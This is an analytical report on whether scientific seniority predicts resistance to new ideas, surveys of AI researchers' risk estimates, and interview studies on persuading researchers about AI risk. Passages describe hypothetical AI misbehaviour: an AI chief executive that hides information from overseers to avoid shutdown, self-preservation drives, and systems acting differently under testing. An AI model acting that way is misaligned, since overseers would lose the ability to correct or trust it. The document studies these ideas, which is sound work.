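Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, followed 1.1 million scholars who had published for at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the work they cited rose from eight years to twelve. It rose faster for scholars whose biggest success came early, and more slowly for those who changed institutions, took up new topics or worked with younger co-authors. Cui and colleagues say they cannot identify the causes of these patterns. Citing older work is also weak evidence that a researcher resists new ideas, because a professor who reads every new paper may still cite the 1995 classic that introduced a method.

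They also report that scientists criticise others' work more as they get older, and that the targets are disproportionately younger. This sounds closer to resistance, but they used software to classify citations and counted everything in a category called "contrast or compare" as criticism. A senior researcher who reports that a student's new method beats the old one by two points could easily be counted as a critic.

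A larger version of this work, covering 12.5 million scientists, appeared in the journal *Science* in 2026. As Steimer (2026), in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, describes it, older scientists did better than younger ones at connecting previously unconnected work, but produced less "disruptive" work, meaning work that replaces earlier ideas. James Evans, one of the researchers, told the University of Chicago that older scientists "are largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them." That goes well beyond the data, because of how the usual index defines disruption. In its standard form it is

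$$D = \frac{i - j}{i + j + k}$$

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. Suppose a young author cites a few obscure recent papers. Fifteen later papers cite the new paper alone, five cite it along with its references, and ten cite only the references, so D is 0.33. An older author writes the identical paper but adds a famous classic to the references. Of the same twenty later papers, twelve now happen to cite something on the list, and 480 others cite the classic without citing the new paper. D falls to −0.008, although the idea is the same and so is its effect on the field.

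Among 64,385 scientists with careers of forty years or more, the chance of producing a paper in the top 10% for disruption fell sharply with career age. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that this result shows only that younger and older researchers have different citation habits.

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied the rise of deep learning, a case much closer to the present dispute. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, displaced older statistical methods in machine learning after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Bao and colleagues traced 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading conferences, in the decade before the breakthrough. They scored each person's "persistence" from 0 to 100 by how closely each year's papers resembled that person's earlier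 ones.

Persistence was only weakly related to academic age and much more strongly related to productivity. Each additional paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence. Researchers in long-standing teams were also more persistent. Past citations made almost no difference, with only 1.5 points separating the top of the citation ranking from the bottom.

In 2014, researchers could carry on as before without a visible penalty. Persistent researchers went on publishing more papers than those who moved, and their citations began to suffer only after about 2015. By 2022, ten extra points of persistence went with a drop of nearly three percentiles in citation rank. Persistence also doesn't always mean resistance to deep learning, since people whose earlier work was already close to it had less reason to change and scored slightly higher on persistence. The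 push for deep learning also came largely from inside the field. In 2013, 65 members of this group accounted for almost two thirds of the submissions to the first conference devoted to deep learning.

### Age, generation and position

Planck's remark combines three possible explanations for why older researchers might reject an idea that younger ones accept. People may become less open as they age. Researchers who trained in a certain period may keep the outlook of that period. Or the older researchers may simply hold the powerful positions, and anyone in such a position would behave the same way.

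Age and generation are especially hard to separate, because a person's age is the calendar year minus the year of birth. If the probability that researchers give to AI catastrophe changes by a points for each year of age, b points for each later year of birth, and c points for each calendar year, then adding any number to a and b and subtracting it from c leaves every prediction the same. Even repeating a survey for decades can't separate these straight-line trends without an outside assumption. *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018) notes that several older studies of ageing scientists ignored generation, and that universities now choose new staff more selectively than they once did. A comparison of professors aged 35 and 65 therefore also compares people hired under different standards.

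Sobchuk and Beheim make Planck's claim easier to study by splitting any change in a group's average into the effects of people who arrive, people who leave and people who change. For example, two people in a department of ten might worry about AI risk. If two sceptics retire, two worried researchers replace them, and one remaining sceptic is persuaded, the share who worry rises from 20% to 50%, with 20 points due to turnover and 10 to persuasion. If Planck's principle is right, turnover should account for nearly all of the change.

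They applied this method to the topics of 23,162 works of fiction by 6,177 authors. Turnover had more effect than individual authors changing their topics, and arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures. Novelists aren't trying to converge on a correct answer, so this is weak evidence about scientists. But the effect of arrivals is relevant to a field growing as fast as AI. If 20% of a field of 1,000 people are worried, and 1,000 newcomers join of whom 60% are worried, the overall share doubles to 40% without anyone dying or changing their mind. Someone comparing surveys taken before and after could easily mistake this for the effect of persuasion.

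Position usually comes with age. The sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists climb the hierarchy as they get older, according to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008). Some of the studies above can partly separate the effects of age and position. In Azoulay and colleagues' sample, the deaths of older stars had a small and uncertain effect, and most of the influx followed the deaths of younger stars. If closed minds had been holding those subfields back, one would expect the oldest stars to have been the most rigid and their deaths to have had the largest effect. The pattern would fit better if stars lose influence late in life, though the researchers did not test that directly.

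Professional standing can also make researchers either more or less willing to accept new ideas. It may have given geologists the security to accept a strange theory, while the most productive machine learning researchers had the most output to lose by changing course. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reports that scientists who keep moving between fields remain innovative throughout their careers, while specialists show the familiar decline. Moving may keep scientists open to new ideas, or those who are already open may be more likely to move. Either way, age alone can't explain a decline that depends so much on how someone has worked. For anyone choosing which professors to approach about AI safety, a record of changing topics may be a better clue than age.

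### The wrong ideas that senior scientists resisted

Evolution, plate tectonics and deep learning all succeeded. Studying only successful ideas makes early acceptance look like good judgement and refusal look like an obstacle, because it leaves out the times when senior scientists were slow to accept an idea that turned out to be false.

A hypothetical example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose 10 of 100 new ideas are right. Senior scientists accept 60% of the right ideas and 10% of the wrong ones, while junior scientists accept 80% and 40%.

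| | Right ideas accepted (of 10) | Wrong ideas accepted (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| Junior | 8 | 36 | 62 |

A historian who studies only the ten right ideas will correctly report that senior scientists are slower to accept them. But the senior scientists judged far better overall, and their acceptance is stronger evidence that an idea is right. An idea that a senior scientist accepts has a 40% chance of being right (6 out of 15), against 18% for one that a junior scientist accepts (8 out of 44). The real numbers could be less favorable to senior scientists, and we can't find out from the studies of Darwin and plate tectonics, because they cover only ideas that turned out to be right.

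Even the successful ideas were often partly wrong when senior scientists first rejected them. Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that continents move. As Trefil points out, Wegener's theory had no mechanism that could move them, and it made false claims, such as that the average height of the continents would increase over time. Geologists who rejected his theory in the 1920s and accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s were accepting a better theory with far more evidence behind it, not simply accepting the same one forty years late.

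Anyone whose idea has been rejected can also cite Planck's remark. Bentrup applies it to a theory that several forces, not tension alone, lift water in trees. Forty-five specialists signed a letter defending the standard theory as the only one consistent with most of the data. Their opposition would look the same whether they were right or merely attached to the old theory, and so would that of professors who dismiss AI risk.

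Opponents can help an idea they reject. Cui and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein spent his later years devising paradoxes to show that quantum mechanics was incomplete. Experimenters later observed some of the strange effects he described, which strengthened the theory. Similarly, a sceptical professor who specifies exactly what a dangerous AI system would have to do, but doubts that any system will do it, gives people worried about AI risk something to test.

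### How AI risk differs from these cases

The scientists in these studies were mostly deciding whether a theory explained things they could already observe, whereas the claim that AI could cause a catastrophe is a forecast. Researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a system tries to avoid shutdown in an experiment, but no evidence like the magnetic record of the ocean floor can show in advance that such behaviour would scale up to disempowering humanity. Geologists' rapid conversion is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI researchers ought to change their minds, or how quickly they will. But it suggests that new observations may persuade established researchers when decades of argument have not.

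Hull and colleagues could also sort people into those who accepted evolution and those who didn't. But an AI researcher who gives catastrophe a probability of 5% has neither accepted nor rejected the idea, and may support quite expensive precautions. It would make little sense to count that person as an opponent who has to retire before the idea can prevail.

Accepting plate tectonics helped geologists do geology, and adopting deep learning helped machine learning researchers get better results and, eventually, more citations. Accepting that AI may be catastrophic does not help anyone write a paper on tumour detection, and for someone who builds more capable systems it may mean that their life's work is adding to the danger. The Darwin study gives some reason to doubt that established researchers, who have more work behind them, will resist this idea more strongly than geologists resisted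 moving continents. Evolution threatened beliefs that many Victorian scientists held dear, and age was still a minor factor in whether they accepted it.

The recent history of AI also makes it hard to say who the old guard is. Before 2012, most machine learning researchers considered deep neural networks impractical. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were among those who kept working on them, and the field has since accepted the idea. All three now hold about as powerful a position as a scientist can, but they disagree about the danger. Hinton and Bengio think AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun does not.

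## Surveys of AI researchers: seniority, familiarity and views of risk

The most recent survey answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the answers for two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the risk at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI progresses rapidly and comes to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work, the median estimates are 5% and 10%.

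Two researchers could accept all of these figures and still disagree about the overall risk. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%, while someone who gave it an 80% chance would put it at 8.4%. They disagree about the speed of progress, so discussing the alignment problem would not bring their estimates closer together.

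The panel's experts are not all AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counted 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals among the 277 experts in one round, and the rest were economists and think tank staff. The question also counts only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much larger survey, conducted in mid-2024, of 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Asked for the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, about 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). But a person's biggest worry tells us little about how likely they think other dangers are. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still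 worry more about misinformation, because it is already here.

The same survey found that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though it did not define AGI. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Convincing a professor that AGI is coming may therefore make them more enthusiastic about developing it.

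O'Donovan and colleagues summarise two other surveys. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Luye Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, thought both were high, so dividing the field into optimists and pessimists would be misleading.

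All such answers go out of date quickly, and people who answered in 2023 or 2024 were thinking about much weaker systems. In April and May 2026, the median LEAP expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that before that round closed, the evaluation group METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

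### The AI Impacts surveys

The most often quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024, and Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the methods described its results as "coming soon".

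A total of 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 survey, 15% of those the invitation reached. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, ten researchers who answered 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 78% would produce this median and mean, though neither figure describes a typical opinion in such a group.

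The answers also depended on the wording. Other randomly chosen respondents estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. This is only one way AI could cause it, so the probability should be no higher than for the broader question. Yet 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% for the broader question. This small difference suggests that respondents did not have settled estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

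A third question was about how good or bad the long-run results would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave such machines an even chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. These results show that a field can come to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more worried about it, but they don't show how any individual reacted to the year's progress, because the surveys had different participants.

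Respondents were more receptive to the alignment problem than one might expect from these probabilities. After reading Stuart Russell's version of it, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016. Many of them, like Anna Weber, had accepted an argument without concluding that they should act differently.

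Respondents had more doubts about power-seeking. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043, and taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. Someone who presents the alignment problem and instrumental convergence as one argument could easily spend the whole conversation on the alignment problem, which the listener already accepts.

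In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. These researchers might still listen to a well-informed colleague, but they would probably have little trust in an outsider's warning at first.

### Does concern fall with seniority?

Grace and colleagues divided the 2023 respondents by three measures of seniority and reported the share of each group that gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. Among all respondents, that share was 57.8%.

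| Measure | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of doctorate | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Time in current field | 5 years or more: 54.4% | 10 years or more: 51.4% | 20 years or more: 48.0% |

Concern falls with seniority on every measure, but not by much. The most cited researchers were within two percentage points of the whole sample. Those who began a doctorate by 2003, and so were probably over 40, were three points below it. Only time in the field makes a noticeable difference, and nearly half of those with at least twenty years' experience still gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 5% or more.

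The table understates the contrast with newcomers because the groups overlap: someone with twenty years in the field is also counted in the five-year group. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half of the sample probably belongs in that group. If so, the overall figure of 57.8% implies a share of about 61% among the newer half, 13 points above the veterans. The table does not give group sizes, but if there were 150 veterans, their 48% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

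The 2022 data show a similar difference. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a reanalysis for people who recruit safety researchers, found that respondents with five years' experience or less rated the risks higher than more experienced respondents did. Since two surveys agree, I would be surprised if the difference were pure chance.

Expectations about timing don't explain the gap. In smaller subsamples, neither time in the field nor citations significantly affected when respondents expected machines to outdo people at everything. Years in AI mattered more than eminence or approximate age, which fits the idea that veterans had seen earlier hype fail. The pattern would also fit a difference in training, because anyone with twenty years in the field in 2023 had entered it long before deep learning took over. Under either explanation, the veterans' lower estimates could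 be more accurate.

Professors also seem to hold views much like those of other AI researchers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Generation Lab, in which 72% of 216 computer science professors were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", and 17% were pessimistic. In their own survey that year, 68% of AI authors thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The questions differ, but the results show no sign of a large gap. Optimism doesn't rule out concern, since 48% of the AI authors who thought good outcomes more likely still gave extremely bad ones at least a 5% chance.

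A bigger difficulty is that most senior researchers don't answer the surveys. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part in the 2023 survey as the average invitee, so only about one in ten did. In the 2019 survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 524 researchers who replied also had lower h-indexes than those who didn't. Some researchers refuse because of their opinions about the subject. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

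Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. People who had thought very little or a little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure can't be due to enthusiasts for AI safety. These points are a good defence of the overall median, but a weaker one of the comparison between junior and senior researchers, because senior sceptics may have been especially likely to ignore the invitation.

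### Academia and industry

The reanalysis of the 2022 data gives contradictory results on whether academics or people in industry are more concerned about AI risk. Its text describes academics as significantly more concerned than people in industry about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but significantly less concerned about the same outcome through loss of control.

The contradiction probably comes from small samples. Only 149 people answered the first question in 2022, and 162 answered the second. If 100 of them were academics and 50 worked in industry, a difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. The post's charts used error bars of one standard error, which make differences look more certain than they are. In the much larger 2023 survey, respondents in academia and industry both had a median of 5%. Another 2022 finding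 also failed to replicate. Respondents who had studied in North America gave the highest risks in the reanalysis, but in 2023 those who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for both the North American and European groups.

Academic and company researchers may still disagree about how AI will develop. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. The academics may lack information that company researchers have, or the company researchers may be too close to their own product to judge it objectively.

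### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Most of these surveys measure one opinion at a time. Field's 2025 survey examined how respondents' opinions relate to each other, which is closer to measuring a world model. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. The academics' median experience was only about five years, so the survey reveals little about senior professors.

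Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Their answers formed two sets of correlated beliefs, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent" perspectives. The table gives the main beliefs in each set.

| Perspective | Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
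| Tool | Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Tool | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Tool | We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Agent | Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Agent | Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

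People who held the tool beliefs also tended to want AGI sooner, while those who held the agent beliefs tended to support precaution. Safety researchers differed most from the others on the off switch and on whether people overstate the risks, and much less on whether AI systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. If that holds in larger samples, a persuader might do better to discuss why switching a system off could fail than to argue that it would develop such a drive. But the averages for safety researchers come from at most ten people, so one or two unusual respondents could shift them a good deal.

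The clusters group statements rather than people. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. A researcher can consistently think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still take it seriously. Anyone who sorts professors into "tool" and "agent" types before a conversation will misjudge many of them.

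### Why familiarity and concern go together

Field also asked how well respondents knew four terms from AI safety. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew the term "well" or "a fair amount". Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and the true share also includes those who chose "heard of it". The alignment problem was much better known, with 47% saying they knew it well or fairly well.

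Researchers can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew the term "instrumental convergence". Such unfamiliarity is not limited to AI safety, since about 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning.

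Those who knew more of the safety terms were somewhat less likely to hold the tool beliefs. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people were familiar with it, so the 15% is about four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to just below zero.

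The few safety researchers might account for much of this weak correlation, because they know the terms and reject the belief. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the five-point familiarity scale, and scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18. This would be true even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

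If Field is right that unfamiliarity causes much of the scepticism, explaining the basic concepts should make people more concerned. But concern could equally lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A third factor, such as the people a researcher works with, could also produce both. A doctoral student whose office mates discuss AI risk will pick up their vocabulary and perhaps their worries, even if the concepts themselves didn't persuade the student.

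The link between familiarity and concern can even arise purely from who responds. In a hypothetical group of 400 researchers, half are familiar with AI safety and half are concerned about it, with no connection between the two, so each of the four combinations has 100 people. If 20% of those who are both familiar and concerned answer a survey, because the subject interests them, but only 10% of everyone else does, then 67% of familiar respondents will be concerned (20 of 30), compared with 50% of unfamiliar ones (10 of 20). People who choose to attend a discussion of the subject can be much further from the average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* repeated the extinction question at a Harvard event, where the median answer beforehand was between 40% and 60%.

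The AI Impacts data show a similar link, and its cause is just as uncertain. In 2023, respondents who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about the subject because it worries them. Even if the thinking did cause the difference, its effect was modest, since the typical respondent who had thought a lot about the question still considered catastrophe unlikely. Randomly assigning what people read can separate cause from selection. Field did this with short passages, which barely changed people's answers.

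### What one survey cannot show about ageing

The gap between newcomers and veterans in 2023 doesn't show that researchers become less worried as they age. The veterans may have held the same view at 25. Some of their more worried contemporaries may also have left for safety organisations or other work, leaving the less concerned ones in the field. Repeating the survey with new respondents helps only a little, because the median for an extremely bad outcome could have stayed at 5% even if many researchers changed their minds, as long as those changes cancelled out or newcomers offset them.

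Distinguishing these possibilities requires questioning the same people more than once, as LEAP does. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, its members estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

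Some participants changed their estimates much more than these small averages suggest. About 15% raised their estimate by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, while 74% stayed within one level of their first estimate. Two separate surveys that didn't track individuals would have shown only the slight average rise. The scale measures how much AI will matter, not how dangerous it will be, and nine months is too short to show any effect of ageing. Still, the experts changed their estimates in that time, and the superforecasters changed theirs about twice as much, despite usually having no specialist knowledge of AI.

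## One-to-one conversations with researchers and what happened afterwards

Most of the evidence on how researchers respond to arguments about AI risk in one-to-one conversations comes from three people who have had many of them: Marius Hobbhahn, David Krueger and Vael Gates. All three were worried about AI and wanted other researchers to take the risk seriously, so none of them was a neutral judge of the results. Only Gates asked nearly everyone the same questions and checked months later whether anything had changed.

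### Hobbhahn's conversations in Tübingen

Hobbhahn began talking to academics about AI safety as a master's student and continued during his doctorate. His 100 to 200 conversations include short chats, group meetings, invited talks, and discussions beside a poster that he and a colleague took to two gatherings of machine learning doctoral students, with about 150 and 200 people. Most of the people he talked to were doctoral students.

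Hobbhahn found bachelor's and master's students the most receptive, although many were years away from doing research and some did not know enough machine learning to discuss the details. Doctoral students could follow a technical argument and usually wanted to hear more, but they had often committed to a topic and saw no safe way to leave it. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests three possible reasons, which are that they remember failed hype, that he was junior to them, and that their status depends on their current field. All three apply to most professors at once, so we can't tell from his conversations which one matters.

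They also can't show that professors in general are dismissive, because he talked with only a handful and some of them were intrigued. If he met six and four dismissed the problem, the true share of dismissive professors could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 96%.

His advice on how to talk to academics draws on many more conversations. At first he tried to convince people, and most discussions felt like failures because hardly anyone changes their life after one talk. He also noticed that he was less willing to engage with criticism, since he was taking it for granted that he was right. He switched to explaining why some people work on AI safety and leaving listeners to draw their own conclusions, a rule he calls "explain don't convince". He stopped mentioning extinction unless someone asked, and started with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of controlling a system that nobody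 can interpret. Academics also took papers more seriously than blog posts, which fits the preference for technical material that 28 researchers showed in a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*

Explaining what other people believe is probably more pleasant for both sides, but it makes success harder to judge, because a professor can listen politely without agreeing with any of it.

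Those who did agree rarely changed their work, which Hobbhahn came to see as a sensible response to academic life. A doctoral student needs publications to get a postdoc, and safety research had few established venues. He had more success when he suggested something close to a person's existing work, such as reward design for someone in reinforcement learning (training systems by reward). In a later comment, after a year of talking more to lawmakers and journalists than to academics, he guessed that fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed their actions.

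Hobbhahn also says the conversations became much easier over about three years. In that time his pitch improved, he became a doctoral student, more respected academics took up the subject, and AI systems became capable enough for people to picture the danger. Because these changes happened together, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the arguments and how much to the person making them.

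### Krueger's hundreds of hours

Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, estimated in *What I talk about when I talk about AI x-risk* (2019) that he had spent 100 to 400 hours discussing the subject with machine learning researchers during his master's and doctorate. He does not say how many researchers he spoke to or how many changed their minds, but he does explain why he thinks most rejected the risk.

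Some researchers misunderstood the claim, for instance by assuming it depends on very capable AI arriving soon or improving very suddenly. Others had never encountered the arguments behind it, particularly instrumental convergence. Still others, for philosophical reasons, were unwilling to reason about the future with probabilities, gave little weight to people not yet born, or thought present problems should always come before hypothetical ones. Many treated the probability of an AI takeover as just above zero and too small to deserve any thought. He suspected that researchers also underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried, though they didn't like to be seen taking their opinions from others.

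An explanation could clear up the first two problems within an hour, but the third is a real disagreement. A researcher who refuses to put a number on an unprecedented event has a respectable position, and repeating the argument for instrumental convergence won't change it. One reader of Krueger's post raised a related objection to his claim that advanced AI raises the risk of extinction by, say, 1%, arguing that even very well calibrated people can't tell 1% from 0.1%. Krueger replied that the figure was only there to illustrate what he meant by a non-trivial risk. By then he had stopped giving his own estimates in conversation and instead stressed how unpredictable the future is, which he says worked well.

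Krueger also presented the whole case at an informal conference session. About 30 people expressed interest and three came. They mostly accepted that reducing the risk would require better technical methods and global coordination, but they were least convinced that the risk existed, mainly because he could not give them a highly plausible, concrete story of how an AI system would get out of control and kill everyone. Three people are too few to generalize from, but Thorstad finds the same gap in the formal arguments, between a system that has reasons to seek power and one that disempowers humanity.

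Krueger's later accounts put more weight on the culture of the field. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), he writes that repeated cycles of hype had led most researchers to stop asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant. Krueger himself assumed at first that the experts must have good reasons not to worry. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he entered the field, nobody was really thinking about the question, and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about extinction. If he is right about the fear, some of the dismissals he and Hobbhahn heard may have come from researchers being cautious with someone they barely knew. He also told the committee that he had seen more researchers become concerned over time.

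### The Gates interviews

People who seek out a conversation about AI safety are unusual, and Gates set out to avoid this weakness of such accounts. According to the project's archive, *Interviews*, 92 of the 97 interviewees came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. The first email described a study of how researchers perceive AI and its future. It did not mention risks from advanced AI, as Gates explained in *Risks from advanced AI June 2022*, a talk at Stanford.

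The emails went to randomly selected people, but those who replied were not a random sample. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% responded, and thought that friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the payment were more likely to reply. Busy senior professors are less likely than most to fit that description.

The interviews took place over Zoom in February and early March 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked about the benefits and risks of AI and what the world would look like in at least 50 years, then asked whether and when AI would be general enough to do the work of a scientist or a chief executive. Gates then presented the alignment problem through an imaginary AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. To illustrate instrumental convergence, Gates described the same system noticing that its plans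 fail when people shut it down, so it starts giving its overseers memos that leave out information they would want. After each example, Gates asked what the interviewee thought of the argument, and they discussed it.

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. The analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which is a lenient standard. One person, who knew what the study was about, coded most of the responses, and Gates did not check all of the coding.

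The interviewees' most common objections to the alignment argument were that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, that humans have alignment problems too, that testing would catch failures before release, that designers would choose better objectives, and that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. They most often objected to instrumental convergence by saying that designers would not give a system such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen interviewees thought misuse was a bigger problem, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

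These objections differ a good deal in strength. Saying that designers will choose a better objective is close to denying the premise that they don't know how to write down what they want. Testing is a better answer, but only if systems behave the same way during tests as they do afterwards. The most serious objection is that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and Thorstad makes the same point in saying that misalignment comes in degrees.

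The conversations also covered whether interviewees would work on alignment. Of the 55 who gave some answer, 13 were interested under certain conditions and three were already doing it. Those who were interested wanted to learn more, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. Others said that it wasn't their problem, that they lacked the right skills, or that they would need to see examples in current systems. Gates tended not to raise the subject with people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen, to avoid frustrating them. Among the 50 people who answered both questions, accepting the alignment argument was nearly unrelated to wanting to work on the problem, as in Anna Weber's case: 31% of those who had rejected the argument expressed interest, compared with 24% of those who had accepted it, plus another 8% who were already in the field.

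### How many people changed their minds

Gates recorded an answer from 58 interviewees on whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview. Of these, 24 (41%) said yes, 22 said no and 12 gave ambiguous answers. The 41% is too high for the whole group, because Gates avoided the question with people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated. Gates also asked it explicitly only in the later interviews, so some of the other 39 interviewees weren't asked because their interviews came too early. If none of the 39 changed their minds, the share falls to 25%, so the true share is probably between 25% and 41%. Some of those who said yes could also have changed their minds about something much less important than the chance of a catastrophe, since the question was about "anything".

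Researchers' answers about when AGI would arrive give a second measure of whether they changed their minds, one that doesn't depend on their noticing a change. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it would. Gates checked the order in four of these cases, and "never" came first in all four. So a fair number of people changed their answer within an hour, although four of the nine changed it only to "more than 200 years".

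On 29 July 2022, between five and six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97. Gates did not contact the other 11 again because they had already agreed to the release of their transcripts. Of the 86, 82 (95%) replied. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action at work.

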